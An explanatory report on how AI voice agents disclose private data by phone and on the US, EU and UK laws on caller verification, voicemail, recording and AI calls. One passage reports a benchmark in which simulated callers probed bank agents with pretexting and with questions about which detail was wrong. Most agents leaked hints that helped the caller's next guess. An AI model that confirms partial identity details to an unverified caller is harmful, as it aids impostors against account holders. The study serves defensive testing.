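# Spoken disclosure by AI voice agents in banking, healthcare and government services

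## How a voice agent handles a call and where it can disclose something

An AI voice agent is a system that holds a spoken conversation, usually by phone, and can look up or change records. Banks use these agents for card requests, clinics for patient intake and reminders, and public agencies for routine questions about benefits. The agent often has to say something private, such as a balance, an appointment with a specialist or the date of a missing payment. A spoken disclosure is any personal or confidential fact the agent says aloud, including a "yes" or "no" in response to a caller's guess.

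Most spoken disclosures go to the person who asked for them and do no harm. The others carry a risk that is harder to control in speech than in text. An agent cannot take back a sentence that someone has already heard, and people near the caller may hear it too. A caller can also lie about who they are while pressing for a quick answer, and on a call even a few seconds of silence feel as if something has gone wrong.

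### Use in 2026

Published figures cover single organisations, and they tend to mix conversational AI with older phone automation. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which tests eleven agents at a fictional bank, lists voice agents among the most widely deployed customer-facing uses of language models but gives no number. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) put an AI phone agent on its national helpline in April 2025. That September, automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. The agency put the share at 40 percent for fiscal year 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). That figure covers call routing and voice recognition together, so the share of calls in which an AI discussed someone's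 own record is probably a good deal lower.

Some large banks still have people speak to customers. At Bank of America, more than 18,000 customer service staff use an AI tool that summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*. Customers have also begun to use AI to make calls. PYMNTS (2026) reports in *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* that Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers. The caller that a bank's agent has to identify may therefore be a machine.

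### Cascade and speech-to-speech

Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. A cascade chains three models. Speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a large language model (the kind of system behind text chatbots) chooses any actions and writes the reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. A speech-to-speech system uses one model to turn the caller's audio directly into a spoken reply, though separate software may still run database lookups. Meyer and colleagues note that the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace, while speech-to-speech models can respond faster and can use tone and other cues that a transcript leaves out.

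A cascade produces its reply as text on a server before converting it to speech. This text matters most for disclosure because an output check (a filter that can block what the agent is about to say) can scan it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models that combine listening, reasoning and speaking leave less of their decision-making visible. Some of these models do generate a text stream alongside the audio. The two designs may also differ less internally than they appear to from outside. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that two models that accept audio directly, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, both relied on internal text representations to make decisions. Explicit cascades did better in background noise.

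Even a cascade usually starts speaking before the whole reply is written. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, estimate that running the three stages one after another would leave the caller waiting in silence for about 1.6 seconds: 400 milliseconds for recognition, 800 for the language model and 400 for synthesis. Their pipeline overlaps the stages, which cuts the estimate to about 0.9 seconds. A buffer collects the model's words until it has a complete sentence, passes that sentence to synthesis, and collects the next one while the caller listens. The caller may therefore hear "Your balance is 6,240" before the model has written the next sentence, so a check on the complete reply would come too late to stop the first one.

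### One call, from greeting to hang-up

*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype cascade that shows the steps a call goes through when a customer rings the bank to ask for a current account balance.

The telephone service first plays a notice that the bank may record the call and that anyone who does not consent should hang up. Recording then starts. The software reads the caller's number from the line and looks it up in the bank's database. The agent takes over the call only if the number is registered.

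When a customer asks for their balance, speech recognition software tuned to the narrow frequency range of phone lines turns the request into text. The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't store the balance, so it issues a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs. A small program runs the request against the bank's data and returns the figure. The model writes a reply containing the figure, and speech synthesis software reads it aloud. The average gap between the caller's words and the agent's is 1.12 seconds. If the customer asks for a person, the telephone service transfers the call. After the call ends, the recording and session log remain, and Gemini writes a summary, which the system stores for compliance and support review.

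Voice agents differ in how much private information the model can access before the caller is authenticated. In *Aegis* (2026), a study of voice-agent security, the simulated bank agent must get a session token from an authentication function and pass it to the balance function. If the bank's program rejects requests without a valid token, this is a verification gate, code outside the language model that blocks access to records until authentication succeeds. The agent that Meyer and colleagues tested is allowed to open the account to compare the caller's answers with what is on file, but is instructed to read nothing back until they match. The private facts are then already in the model's input, and only its instructions keep it from saying them.

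### When the caller stops, and when the caller interrupts

A voice agent has to infer from the sound of a call when the caller has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a set length of silence. Qiu and colleagues use 700 milliseconds. LiveKit's *Turn-taking tuning*, a guide to a common framework for building voice agents, lists a default minimum wait of half a second and a maximum of three seconds. Other detectors also consider the caller's words. OpenAI offers developers one that treats a trailing "uhhm" as a sign that the caller hasn't finished and waits longer, which makes replies slower.

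These detectors sometimes mistake a gap in the audio for the end of a turn. In *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice*, Jiang, Fu and Zhu (2026) replayed a real trace of lost network packets, and the model answered after hearing only half an utterance. Under packet loss the false-interruption rate was 46.0 percent; software that also took account of network conditions cut it to 0.9 percent. Most such errors are merely annoying, but some could disclose private information. If a customer says "read me my balance", pauses because a colleague has walked in, and then adds "no, not now", an agent that answers during the pause could reveal the balance to the colleague.

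Once the agent has started speaking, the caller can try to stop it by talking over it, which engineers call barge-in. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the caller's speech interrupts the agent and returns it to listening. The software then has to correct its history of the conversation, because the model may have produced more than the caller heard. Microsoft documents a command that cuts the agent's last message at a given millisecond of audio, and a reply in the support thread *Livekit interrupt logic* says the history should match what the user actually heard. This correction changes only the agent's record, so anyone who overheard the first half of an account balance still knows it. LiveKit explains that developers can also turn interruption off, in which case a caller who notices someone listening has to hang up or cover the phone to keep the rest from being overheard.

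Xu and colleagues treat stopping speech and cancelling a prepared action as separate decisions. An agent that stops talking when it hears "no, wait" may still post a statement to an old address. They add that the system has to work out who spoke and whether the words were meant for it, since an agent that attributes a remark to the wrong speaker can carry out a request for the wrong person. On a phone call, that remark could come from a bystander, meaning anyone other than the caller who can hear the call or whose speech the agent picks up.

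### Something known, held or inherent

Authentication means checking that a caller is the person they say they are. There are three kinds of evidence, usually called factors. The first is something the caller knows, such as a PIN or, in what the industry calls knowledge-based verification, a birth date or the amount of the last bill. The second is something the caller has, which on the phone is typically the handset whose number the bank has on file. The third is something inherent to the caller, which on the phone means the voice, compared with a stored voiceprint (a numerical model of how that person sounds). The prototype by Dhagat and colleagues uses the first two factors, in the form of a PIN and the registered phone number.

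A registered number identifies the phone line but not the person using it. The prototype requires a PIN to activate or block a card, but its designers do not list balance enquiries among the tasks that need one, so a relative who picked up the customer's phone could apparently hear the balance. Callers may key in the PIN or say it, and saying it reveals it to anyone within earshot and leaves it in the recording. Xu and colleagues also stress that recognising a speaker does not establish that the speaker has authority to make the request.

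### Where a private fact can escape

The most direct way to get someone's data from a voice agent is pretexting, which means pretending to be that person or someone entitled to the data. It works if the caller passes the identity check or persuades the agent to skip it. The agent then discloses the data in an ordinary reply, and the call may look normal in the log.

A bystander can overhear private information without deceiving the agent. During authentication, people nearby may hear the caller say a birth date or account digits. Afterwards, they can also hear private details from the agent if the phone is on loudspeaker or connected to a car. Read-back, in which the agent repeats a detail so that the caller can confirm it, exposes that detail a second time. A human clerk cannot see the caller's surroundings either, but may think to ask whether it is a good time to talk.

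When the agent places a call, for instance to ring back a customer whose line dropped, it may reach voicemail. The agent cannot tell from the pick-up alone whether a person or a machine has answered. If it gives private information immediately and the call has gone to voicemail, anyone who later plays the message can hear it.

An agent can disclose a fact by confirming a caller's guess, which is easy to overlook because the agent never states the fact itself. If the caller knows only that a balance lies between 0 and 10,000, an answer to "is the balance over 5,000?" halves the range, and ten well-chosen questions narrow it to within about 10. This can also happen during the identity check, where an agent that replies "the phone number doesn't match" also indicates that the name did. Meyer and colleagues had a simulated caller probe for which detail was wrong, and the agents handled only 13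 of 33 such calls correctly. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller used a branch-manager story to try to get round verification. The exact counts are uncertain because a single language model graded the calls, with no human judgements to check it against. But the gap is wide enough that it probably reflects a real weakness, in which the agents refused to act for an unverified caller but still helped that caller guess better next time.

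Finally, information can be disclosed after the call ends. In Dhagat and colleagues' prototype, a balance spoken once can remain in the audio recording, the session log and the written summary. Anyone with access to any of the three, including an intruder, can find it there. The same files may also contain anything the caller said aloud to prove their identity.

### The same request in a logged-in chat

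In the bank's own app, the customer logs in with a password, fingerprint or face before the conversation starts, so a stranger cannot get authenticated by persuading the model. The customer types the question and presses send, which marks the end of the turn. The model makes the same tool call, and the bank's program can restrict it to the records of the logged-in account. The reply exists as complete text, so a filter can hold it back for a moment without disrupting the conversation much, and a bystander would have to look at the screen to read it. Text can still leak through, for example, an unlocked phone, a stolen password or a stored chat history. The model itself is also not dramatically more reliable in text. *From Text to Voice* (2026) describes converting text-based tests of tool calling into speech; on one of them, Confetti, accuracy was lower in voice by between 1.8 percentage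 points (Qwen3-Omni) and 4.8 (GPT-Realtime-1.5). For disclosure, the larger differences between text and voice are probably in how the bank establishes who is asking and in who else can see or hear the answer.

### A hospital with a test result, a benefits agency with a payment query

When a hospital's agent rings a patient with a test result, the hospital knows which number it dialled but not who picked up, and the person who picked up has good reason not to give a birth date to an unknown caller. A greeting such as "this is the oncology clinic, calling for", followed by the patient's name, can disclose something to a spouse or flatmate before any identity check begins. Reaching voicemail is also an everyday outcome for the hospital, though a side issue for the bank. A hospital cannot withdraw a diagnosis that a patient's employer has overheard, whereas a bank can refund money or replace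 a card. The software looks much the same in both settings. Qiu and colleagues give their example hospital receptionist five functions, one of which fetches patient information while the others deal with appointments and doctors, so even a call about a booking can give the model access to a patient's details.

A benefits agency mostly answers calls. SSA's agent opens with "How can I help you today?" and lets callers ask for a person by saying "agent". SSA OIG, the agency's inspector general, lists benefit verification and claim status among the helpline's automated services. A caller who asks why a payment has not arrived may need to hear about a changed bank account, an overpayment or a disability review. Such callers often find the phone difficult. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid group in Philadelphia, told AARP that many of the group's clients have mental health or cognitive problems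 and need a trained person on the line. A son or carer who speaks for the beneficiary, with or without formal authority, may sound just like a pretexter.

A strict identity check shuts out some of these callers, but loosening it can let their money go to the wrong account. Until 14 April 2025, SSA's human staff could change the account that received someone's benefits after the caller confirmed certain personal details by phone. For the last three months of 2023, SSA OIG (2025) identified 3,109 people who reported a missing payment after national helpline staff made such a change. It concluded that the beneficiaries had not always authorised the change.

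## Legal rules on verifying callers and saying personal data aloud

US law has no general rule on how an organisation must identify a caller before it reads out a record. A clinic, a bank, a debt collector and a tax agency each answer to a different statute, whereas European and British law puts nearly all of them under one. Most of these rules predate language models, but the duties fall on the organisation whether a clerk or a program speaks to the caller. A few provisions use terms that are hard to apply to a machine, such as "employee" and "professional judgment", and these leave the most room for dispute about voice agents.

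### Health records under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs most US medical information. Its privacy rules bind health plans, nearly all doctors and hospitals, and the vendors that handle patient data for them. The rules cover spoken information as well as paper and electronic records.

HIPAA requires a provider to "verify the identity of a person requesting protected health information", and that person's authority to have it, unless the provider already knows them. This is the current text in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The federal health department, HHS, last amended the section in 2013. HHS confirms in its *Guidance on How the HIPAA Rules Permit Covered Health Care Providers*, last reviewed in June 2022, that a provider may check identity orally or in writing and that the rules mandate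 no specific method. A voice agent that asks for a name and birth date can therefore comply, even though a spouse could usually answer both questions.

HHS reminds providers that civil rights law generally requires them to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with anyone else, including when checking their identity. Providers must also offer language help to callers who need it. If an agent misrecognises a caller's slurred speech and turns them away as unverified, the clinic could be in breach of these duties even if the agent disclosed nothing.

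HIPAA's verification duty concerns a person "requesting" information, which fits an incoming call. When the clinic's agent places the call, the person who answers has requested nothing, but the clinic must still use reasonable safeguards and share information only with someone HIPAA allows to receive it. In practice, the agent should still find out who has answered before it explains why it is calling.

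Different rules apply to relatives and friends. A provider may tell them facts directly relevant to their part in the patient's care or in paying for it. If the patient is available, the provider must first get the patient's agreement, give the patient a chance to object, or reasonably infer from the circumstances that the patient does not mind. If the patient is absent or incapacitated, the provider uses professional judgment to decide what serves the patient's interests. The eCFR text exempts these disclosures from the ordinary identity check and treats the verification duty as met when the provider relies on professional judgment. A nurse who has met a patient's daughter may therefore tell her by phone when to collect her father.

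A voice agent probably cannot use the same latitude. The verification rule does not address whether software can exercise professional judgment. A clinic might argue that its staff exercised that judgment when they wrote the agent's instructions, but they wrote them before hearing the caller's account of the patient. A safer design lets the agent speak to relatives the patient has already named in the record and transfers everyone else to a person.

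HIPAA also has a minimum necessary standard, which limits the information that an organisation uses or discloses to what the task requires. The standard does not apply to disclosures to the patient. Patients have a right to see nearly all of their own records, and a clinic could otherwise use the standard to withhold them. Once an agent has authenticated a patient, the standard does not stop it from reading out a pathology report when the patient only wanted an appointment time. It does limit what the clinic's software may look at to complete the task. Under the eCFR text, a provider may not use an entire medical record for a task covered by the standard unless it can specifically justify doing so, and an agent that loads the full chart to confirm a booking would be hard to defend.

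HIPAA does not treat an overheard disclosure as a violation if it is limited, is a by-product of a permitted disclosure, and occurs despite reasonable safeguards. This is called an incidental disclosure. If an agent tells a verified patient an appointment time and a passenger in the patient's car overhears it, the disclosure to the passenger is probably incidental. If the agent skips the identity check and tells the passenger the time, the exemption does not apply, because HIPAA did not permit the underlying disclosure.

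A clinic that wrongly discloses a patient's information must normally notify the patient within 60 days, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. When HHS wrote its breach rules, it gave the example of a nurse who hands a patient someone else's discharge papers, notices, and quickly takes them back. If the patient could not have read them, the hospital need not treat this as a breach. A voice agent cannot take back a diagnosis it has spoken to the wrong person, so the clinic could not make the same argument.

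Separate federal rules protect records of drug and alcohol treatment. A treatment programme that refuses a request for records must do so without revealing whether the named person is or was a patient. Saying "I can't discuss her treatment without her consent" breaks this rule because it implies that she has been treated. A voice agent for such a programme therefore needs to give the same reply whether or not the person has ever been a patient.

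### HHS guidance on audio-only care

HHS wrote its audio-only guidance to explain how providers could treat patients by phone after the department's pandemic leniency ended in 2023. It had human clinicians in mind and did not mention voice agents, but the rules explained in the guidance also bind providers that use them.

HHS expects providers to hold these calls in private settings where feasible. A provider who shares an office with a colleague or family member must still use reasonable safeguards, and HHS gives the examples of lowering one's voice and not using speakerphone. Both protect against people near the provider overhearing the call. A voice agent runs on a server with nobody nearby to overhear it, so it already satisfies this advice.

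Bystanders are much more likely to be at the patient's end of the call, where HHS asks little of providers. Its guidance says a provider is not responsible for the privacy or security of health information once the patient's phone has received it. An agent that begins by asking whether the patient can talk privately would therefore go beyond the guidance. A regulator might still come to see the question as a reasonable safeguard, since software can ask it on every call and it adds only a few seconds.

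Under the guidance, HIPAA's Security Rule, which sets technical protections for electronic health information, does not apply when a provider speaks over a traditional landline, because HHS does not regard the information as electronic. The rule does apply when the provider uses internet calling, a mobile network or a phone app, and to technology that records or transcribes the session. Patients may call from any phone, because whether the rule applies depends on the provider's equipment.

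A voice agent can hardly qualify for the landline exception, because it has to convert the call to data even if the call arrives over copper wire. A cascaded agent also produces a transcript. The clinic must therefore include the agent in its security risk analysis. HHS's questions for that analysis include whether outsiders could intercept the call, whether the technology supports encryption, and whether an unauthorised person could access stored recordings or transcripts.

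A healthcare provider that uses an outside vendor to handle patient information on calls generally needs a HIPAA agreement with that vendor. A phone company that only connects calls is a conduit and needs no agreement. A company that stores recordings or transcripts for the provider does need one, as does the developer of an app that translates conversations, because the app creates and receives patient information. HHS does not list AI phone agents among its examples, but a vendor whose software listens to patients, looks up their records and composes replies does at least as much with patient information as the translation app, so it would also need an agreement. HIPAA would then bind the vendor directly.

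### Banks and the ban on pretexting

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 punishes people who lie to obtain bank customers' information, including over the phone, and requires banks to protect that information.

The U.S. Code's *Title 15* bans pretexting. Nobody may obtain another person's customer information, or try to, by making a false statement "to an officer, employee, or agent of a financial institution", lying to the customer, or using forged or stolen documents. It also bans asking someone else to get the information in these ways. Anyone who breaks the ban knowingly and intentionally faces up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they were breaking another federal law at the same time or the offence was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Because the ban covers attempts, a caller can commit the offence even if the bank discloses nothing.

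The wording leaves it unclear whether the law covers a caller who lies only to software. Software is neither an officer nor an employee, and in 1999 "agent" meant a person or company acting on the bank's behalf. A defendant could argue that no officer, employee or agent heard the lie. Prosecutors could reply that the vendor running the system is the bank's agent, or that a statement to the bank's phone line is a statement to the bank. The prosecutors' view fits the law's purpose better and would probably prevail, but courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

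The ban has exceptions, including one for financial institutions testing their own security procedures. A bank, or someone acting for it, may call the bank's voice agent under a false name to check whether the agent discloses personal data. The exception does not mention independent researchers, who would be wise to get the bank's agreement first.

The bank's own duty comes from a different part of the Act. Federal regulators implement it through security guidelines that require banks to safeguard information about people who hold products for personal, family or household use. Under these guidelines, each bank must consider controls that stop employees from giving customer information to people who seek it by fraud. That provision refers to employees, but the guidelines also require each bank to control access to its customer information systems, so they still apply when a voice agent replaces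 an employee. The duty is to run a suitable security programme, so one mistaken disclosure does not prove a breach. The guidelines do not prescribe an identity check for phone calls.

The regulators give more detail in *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, issued in August 2021 through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The document imposes no new requirements, but its examples of practices that examiners regard as effective still matter to the institutions they supervise.

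A section on call centres warns that attackers often deceive phone staff into resetting passwords, which opens the way to accounts and confidential information. For such resets FFIEC lists stronger checks:

- a one-time code sent to a device the bank already has on file, or generated by an authenticator app
- a call back to a phone number already on file
- a video chat to confirm identity
- biometric voice recognition.

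The FFIEC also suggests watching for calls from unusual locations or unidentifiable numbers, and training staff in the reset procedure. A bank can program a voice agent to follow that procedure, for instance by blocking a reset until the customer has returned the code.

FFIEC's general advice on high-risk transactions covers reading out a balance, although its call-centre section sets no standard for doing so. FFIEC judges risk by the sensitivity and amount of information accessed as well as the money involved. It considers a single authentication factor inadequate for customers making high-risk transactions, even with other security layers. A bank could reasonably conclude that a caller needs two factors to hear six months of transactions but none to hear the branch's opening hours. For identity checks on new customers, FFIEC adds that reliable methods generally do not depend solely on knowledge-based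 questions, which many phone lines still rely on.

### Debt collectors and voicemail

Debt collection has the most exact US rules on what a caller may say, set out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation F. The rules apply to debt collectors, which the eCFR's *§ 1006.2 Definitions*, in the text current to August 2026, defines mainly as businesses that collect debts owed to someone else. A bank that collects from its own customers in its own name is not a debt collector under this definition. A vendor whose voice agent regularly pursues overdue accounts for several banks may well be one, unless it took on the accounts before they were in default. Regulation F and HIPAA can both apply to the same call, as when a hospital hires an agency to collect unpaid bills.

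With some exceptions, a collector may communicate about a debt only with the consumer, a term that here includes the consumer's spouse. A collector may therefore discuss a woman's credit card debt with her husband but not with her mother or flatmate. Communication means conveying information about a debt, directly or indirectly, to any person through any medium. An agent that answers "yes" when a flatmate asks whether the call is about money owed has probably communicated about the debt.

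Regulation F requires debt collectors to tell the consumer, in their first communication, that they are trying to collect a debt. A voice agent that says this before it knows who is listening may reveal the debt to a third party, so it has to verify the person's identity first.

Voicemail poses the same problem, and the caller cannot question whoever hears the message. Regulation F therefore lets debt collectors leave a "limited-content message", a voicemail that does not count as a communication about a debt. It must include a business name that does not reveal that the caller is a debt collector, a request to reply, the name of at least one natural person whom the consumer can contact, and a phone number. It may also include a greeting, the date and time, suggested times to reply, and a statement that any of the company's representatives can help. A message with any other content does not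 qualify.

The requirement to name a natural person is the clearest case in these rules where it matters that the speaker is a machine. A message that asks the consumer to call back "Ava, our virtual assistant" and names nobody else does not meet this requirement, because Ava is not a natural person. The agent can still leave the message if it names a human to call back. The CFPB's *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* confirm that collectors may use pre-recorded messages for this purpose, though separate law on automated calls may restrict them.

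Neither list of content for a limited-content message includes a notice that the caller is an AI, so a voicemail with that notice would lose its protected status. The CFPB takes the same approach to statements that state law requires a collector to add. A voicemail containing one is no longer a limited-content message, but it is a communication only if it conveys information about a debt. "I am an automated assistant" conveys no information about a debt, so a collector who adds it would lose the guaranteed protection but would probably still comply.

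The bureau says that a limited-content message cut off halfway is not a communication, because none of the permitted content concerns a debt. If a fragment does mention a debt, it is a communication, however short. The bureau discusses a voicemail from a 2012 court case, which said "This is a call from a debt collector" and left a number to ring. The rule does not protect that message, although the court held that it was not a communication in the circumstances. ACA International, the collectors' trade association, warns that a voicemail no longer qualifies as a limited-content message if the caller ID shows a name that reveals the collector's business, whatever the agent says.

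Because the list is fixed, a collector can store the permitted sentences and let the agent choose among them, so the language model never composes the voicemail.

### Federal records and tax information

The Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies and contractors that run record systems for them. It does not generally bind state benefits offices, which follow state law and the rules of the federal programmes they administer. Under the Act, an agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone else "by any means of communication", which includes speech, without that person's written consent, unless a listed exception applies. People have a right to access their own records, and each agency sets its own procedure for checking who is asking.

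The Social Security Administration's Privacy Act regulations let someone who makes a request by phone prove their identity by giving details that match the record, a form of knowledge-based verification. If the details are not enough, the person must write or come in. The agency does not accept phone requests for access to especially sensitive records, such as medical ones. A voice agent that follows these regulations therefore needs to check what kind of record it is about to read from, as well as who is calling.

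The Privacy Act is stricter than HIPAA about disclosure to family members, with no general exception for relatives who help with someone's affairs. A son who calls about his mother's missing payment needs her consent, or formal authority to act for her, before the agency can discuss her record. Where the agency's rules allow it, a human clerk can ask the mother to come to the phone, verify her identity and get her permission. An AI agent could do the same, but it would have to tell the two voices apart.

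The Act also has its own pretexting offence. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully obtains a record "from an agency under false pretenses" commits a misdemeanour and can be fined up to $5,000, a far lighter penalty than the one for deceiving a bank. The wording covers deceiving a machine, because the record has to come from the agency but nobody there has to have heard the lie.

Tax information has stricter protection. Section 6103 of the tax code forbids federal officers and employees, and many others who receive tax data, from disclosing a return or "return information", which covers income, payments, debts and whether the tax agency is examining someone's return. The statute defines disclosure as making the information known to any person in any manner whatever, which includes a spoken "yes". Wilful disclosure is a felony, and a taxpayer can sue over a negligent disclosure and recover at least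 $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure.

Taxpayers can get their own information and can authorise someone else to receive it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can accept spoken permission in some cases, such as when a taxpayer brings a friend onto the call to help, but it must first confirm who both people are. Taxpayers can sue over an unlawful disclosure only if it was made by an officer or employee, or by certain others with access to tax data. If a voice agent discloses the information, the taxpayer may have to show that a person was negligent in designing or supervising it. The ban on disclosure would still apply to the IRS, but the claim could be harder to prove than if a clerk had misread a name.

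### NIST on security questions and voiceprints

Federal agencies also follow identity standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many companies use voluntarily. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the first full revision since 2017, rule out two methods common on phone lines.

NIST states that a service "SHALL NOT" use knowledge-based verification for identity verification, the step that links a new applicant to a real person. NIST adds in its chapter *Identity Proofing Requirements* that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity. A service may still use knowledge questions to help detect fraud, where a wrong answer can raise suspicion but a right answer cannot prove who someone is.

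The second is the voice. In its volume on authentication, NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user holds, and prohibits voice comparison altogether. It urges caution about biometrics in general because matching is probabilistic, the error rates do not account for deliberate impersonation, and people's biological characteristics are not secret. Anyone who has spoken on a video or left a voicemail, for example, has given out a sample of their voice. The enrolment volume is less strict and still lists voiceprints among the biometric characteristics that a service might compare with official records when someone first applies.

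The newer standard's prohibition conflicts with the banking guidance, which lists voice recognition as a stronger check for resetting passwords. A bank that relies on voiceprints can therefore cite its own regulators. The newer standard deserves more weight on this technical question, particularly because voice cloning has improved a great deal since 2021.

NIST still accepts codes sent by text message or voice call, but this is the only method it classes as "restricted". A service that uses it has to warn people about the risks, offer an alternative and plan for possibly replacing it. Codes must have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Before sending one, a service should consider warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. NIST also cautions that these codes do not resist phishing. A fraudster can ring the customer, pretend to be the bank, ask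 for the code and repeat it to the bank's voice agent before it expires.

NIST requires a service to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. The bank agents that Meyer and colleagues tested often failed to do this. To comply, an agent should respond to a failed check with a general reply, such as "I couldn't verify you with those details."

The NIST guidelines are optional for private companies and state governments. They apply to online services and do not directly bind phone lines. NIST mentions call centres as a separate identity mechanism that organisations should consider alongside online services. A federal agency may therefore have to refuse a birth date as proof of identity when someone opens an online account but still accept it when the same person phones, which gives fraudsters an obvious reason to choose the phone. An agency could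 close the gap by holding its voice agent to the online standard, but this would shut out callers who have neither a mobile phone nor an internet account.

### The GDPR and UK law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across sectors, including to clinics, banks and public bodies, and to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It requires organisations to keep personal data secure to a degree appropriate to the risk, and sets extra limits on health data and on biometrics used to identify people. Like HIPAA, it lets organisations choose how to meet the required standard.

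The EU's highest court held in 2024, in a case about a Finnish court's records, that disclosing personal data orally counts as processing it, and that the GDPR applies if the data comes from a filing system. The GDPR also covers all automated processing of personal data, so it applies whenever a voice agent retrieves a personal fact from a database and speaks it, though it might not apply to a receptionist who repeats gossip from memory.

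Under the GDPR, people who exercise their data rights, for instance by asking what an organisation holds about them, can request a spoken answer. The organisation may then answer orally, "provided that the identity of the data subject is proven by other means". The caller's own word about who they are is not enough. If the organisation has reasonable doubts about the caller's identity, it may ask for more information, but only what it needs to confirm that identity. This limit discourages agents from collecting a long list of personal details before every answer, when anyone near the caller could also overhear those details.

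The general security duty governs everyday calls, and regulators have enforced it. A German regulator fined the telecoms provider 1&1 €9.55 million because callers could get customer information by giving a name and date of birth. In 2020 a court upheld the fine but cut it to €900,000. US health regulators might well allow a clinic to verify callers with the same two details.

If a voice agent discloses personal data to the wrong person, the GDPR treats this as a personal data breach. The organisation must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the person affected. However, the organisation may not notice the breach, and so not report it, because a call in which an impostor passed the identity check looks like any other.

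One GDPR provision applies only when a machine makes the decision. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This might cover an agent that locks someone out of their benefits with no one to appeal to, but it is unlikely to cover a failed identity check that leads to a human operator.

The UK kept the GDPR's core duties after leaving the EU. Under a 2025 reform, if an organisation needs proof of identity before answering a data request, the deadline does not start until it receives that proof. The same reform relaxed the rules on automated decisions but did not weaken the duty to keep data secure. UK law also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. As with the US Privacy Act, a caller who lies to obtain data can commit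 this offence even if no human hears the lie. A separate statute forbids HM Revenue and Customs officials to disclose information they hold except for listed purposes, and makes it a crime to disclose, without authority, information that identifies a taxpayer.

### A voicemail from a clinic, a debt collector and a tax office

Suppose Maria Lopez, who lives in the United States, has an abnormal test result, an overdue credit card debt that her bank has passed to a collection agency, and a tax return under examination. Three voice agents call her home number on the same afternoon. Each reaches a generic voicemail greeting, and her roommate will hear the messages before she does.

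The clinic has the most freedom. HIPAA allows providers to leave messages, and HHS advises them to limit what they say, for example to their name, number and the details needed to confirm an appointment. The agent could say, "This is Riverside Clinic with a message for Maria Lopez. Please call us on 555-0110." It should leave out the result and the name of any specialist department. If Maria has made a reasonable request that the clinic use only her mobile, the clinic must comply, and the agent should not have called this number.

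The debt collector effectively has a script. Its agent could say, "Hello. Please call Dana Reed at Northgate Associates on 555-0142." That includes every required item, provided Dana Reed is a real person Maria can reach and the company's name does not suggest debt collection. The agent should not introduce itself as Dana, which would be false. Maria's name is on neither the required nor the optional list, so a plain "hello" is the safest greeting. Although the clinic may say "we need to talk to you about your appointment", the collector would lose the rule's protection by adding even "this is an important matter".

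The statute gives the tax office no such script, and the definition of return information lets it say little. Saying "This is about the examination of your return" or mentioning a balance due would disclose a protected fact to the flatmate. The agent could give a name and a number and ask Maria to call. Naming the IRS without giving a reason for the call is probably defensible, since everyone has some reason to deal with the tax authority, but the flatmate may still draw conclusions. Leaving the name out is also a problem, because an anonymous request to call back about something unspecified sounds like a scam.

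The law lets the IRS hand Maria's tax debt to a private collection agency. If it later does so, the agency must follow both tax confidentiality and debt collection law. Its voice agent would then need a message that satisfies both, and the collector's bare script is the obvious choice.

If the flatmate picks up, the collector's agent can no longer rely on the limited-content rule, which protects only voicemail, although the same words would still reveal nothing about a debt. All three agents should ask for Maria and, if she is out, say only that they will try again. If the flatmate asks, "Is this about her test?", the clinic's agent has to decline to answer every time, even when it is calling about something else. If it said "no" on those days, its refusal to answer on other days could suggest that the call was about the test.

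## Legal rules on announcing the AI, recording the call and keeping voice data

A business's AI voice agent often has to give notices in the first few seconds of a call, usually before it knows who is listening. Depending on the place and the type of call, it must name the business, say that it is an AI, or warn that it is recording. After the call, some rules require the business to keep the audio, and others forbid it from keeping parts of the audio. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same payment call.

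### Consent and identification when the agent places the call

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Act, ruled unanimously that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. According to Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, the ruling applies to "current AI technologies that resemble human voices" and requires callers to get prior express consent from the person they call, except in emergencies and for a list of exempt calls.

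Marketing calls need written consent, but appointment reminders and calls about an account do not. The FCC has long accepted that people who give a business their number agree to be called about their dealings with it, so a patient who writes a mobile number on a registration form has probably consented to a reminder in an AI voice.

That consent does not carry over to someone who later gets the same number. Callers can first check the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database, and the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that those who do have some protection from liability if the database wrongly shows no change. The check is also an inexpensive way to protect privacy, since it helps keep callers from discussing the old holder's account with the new holder.

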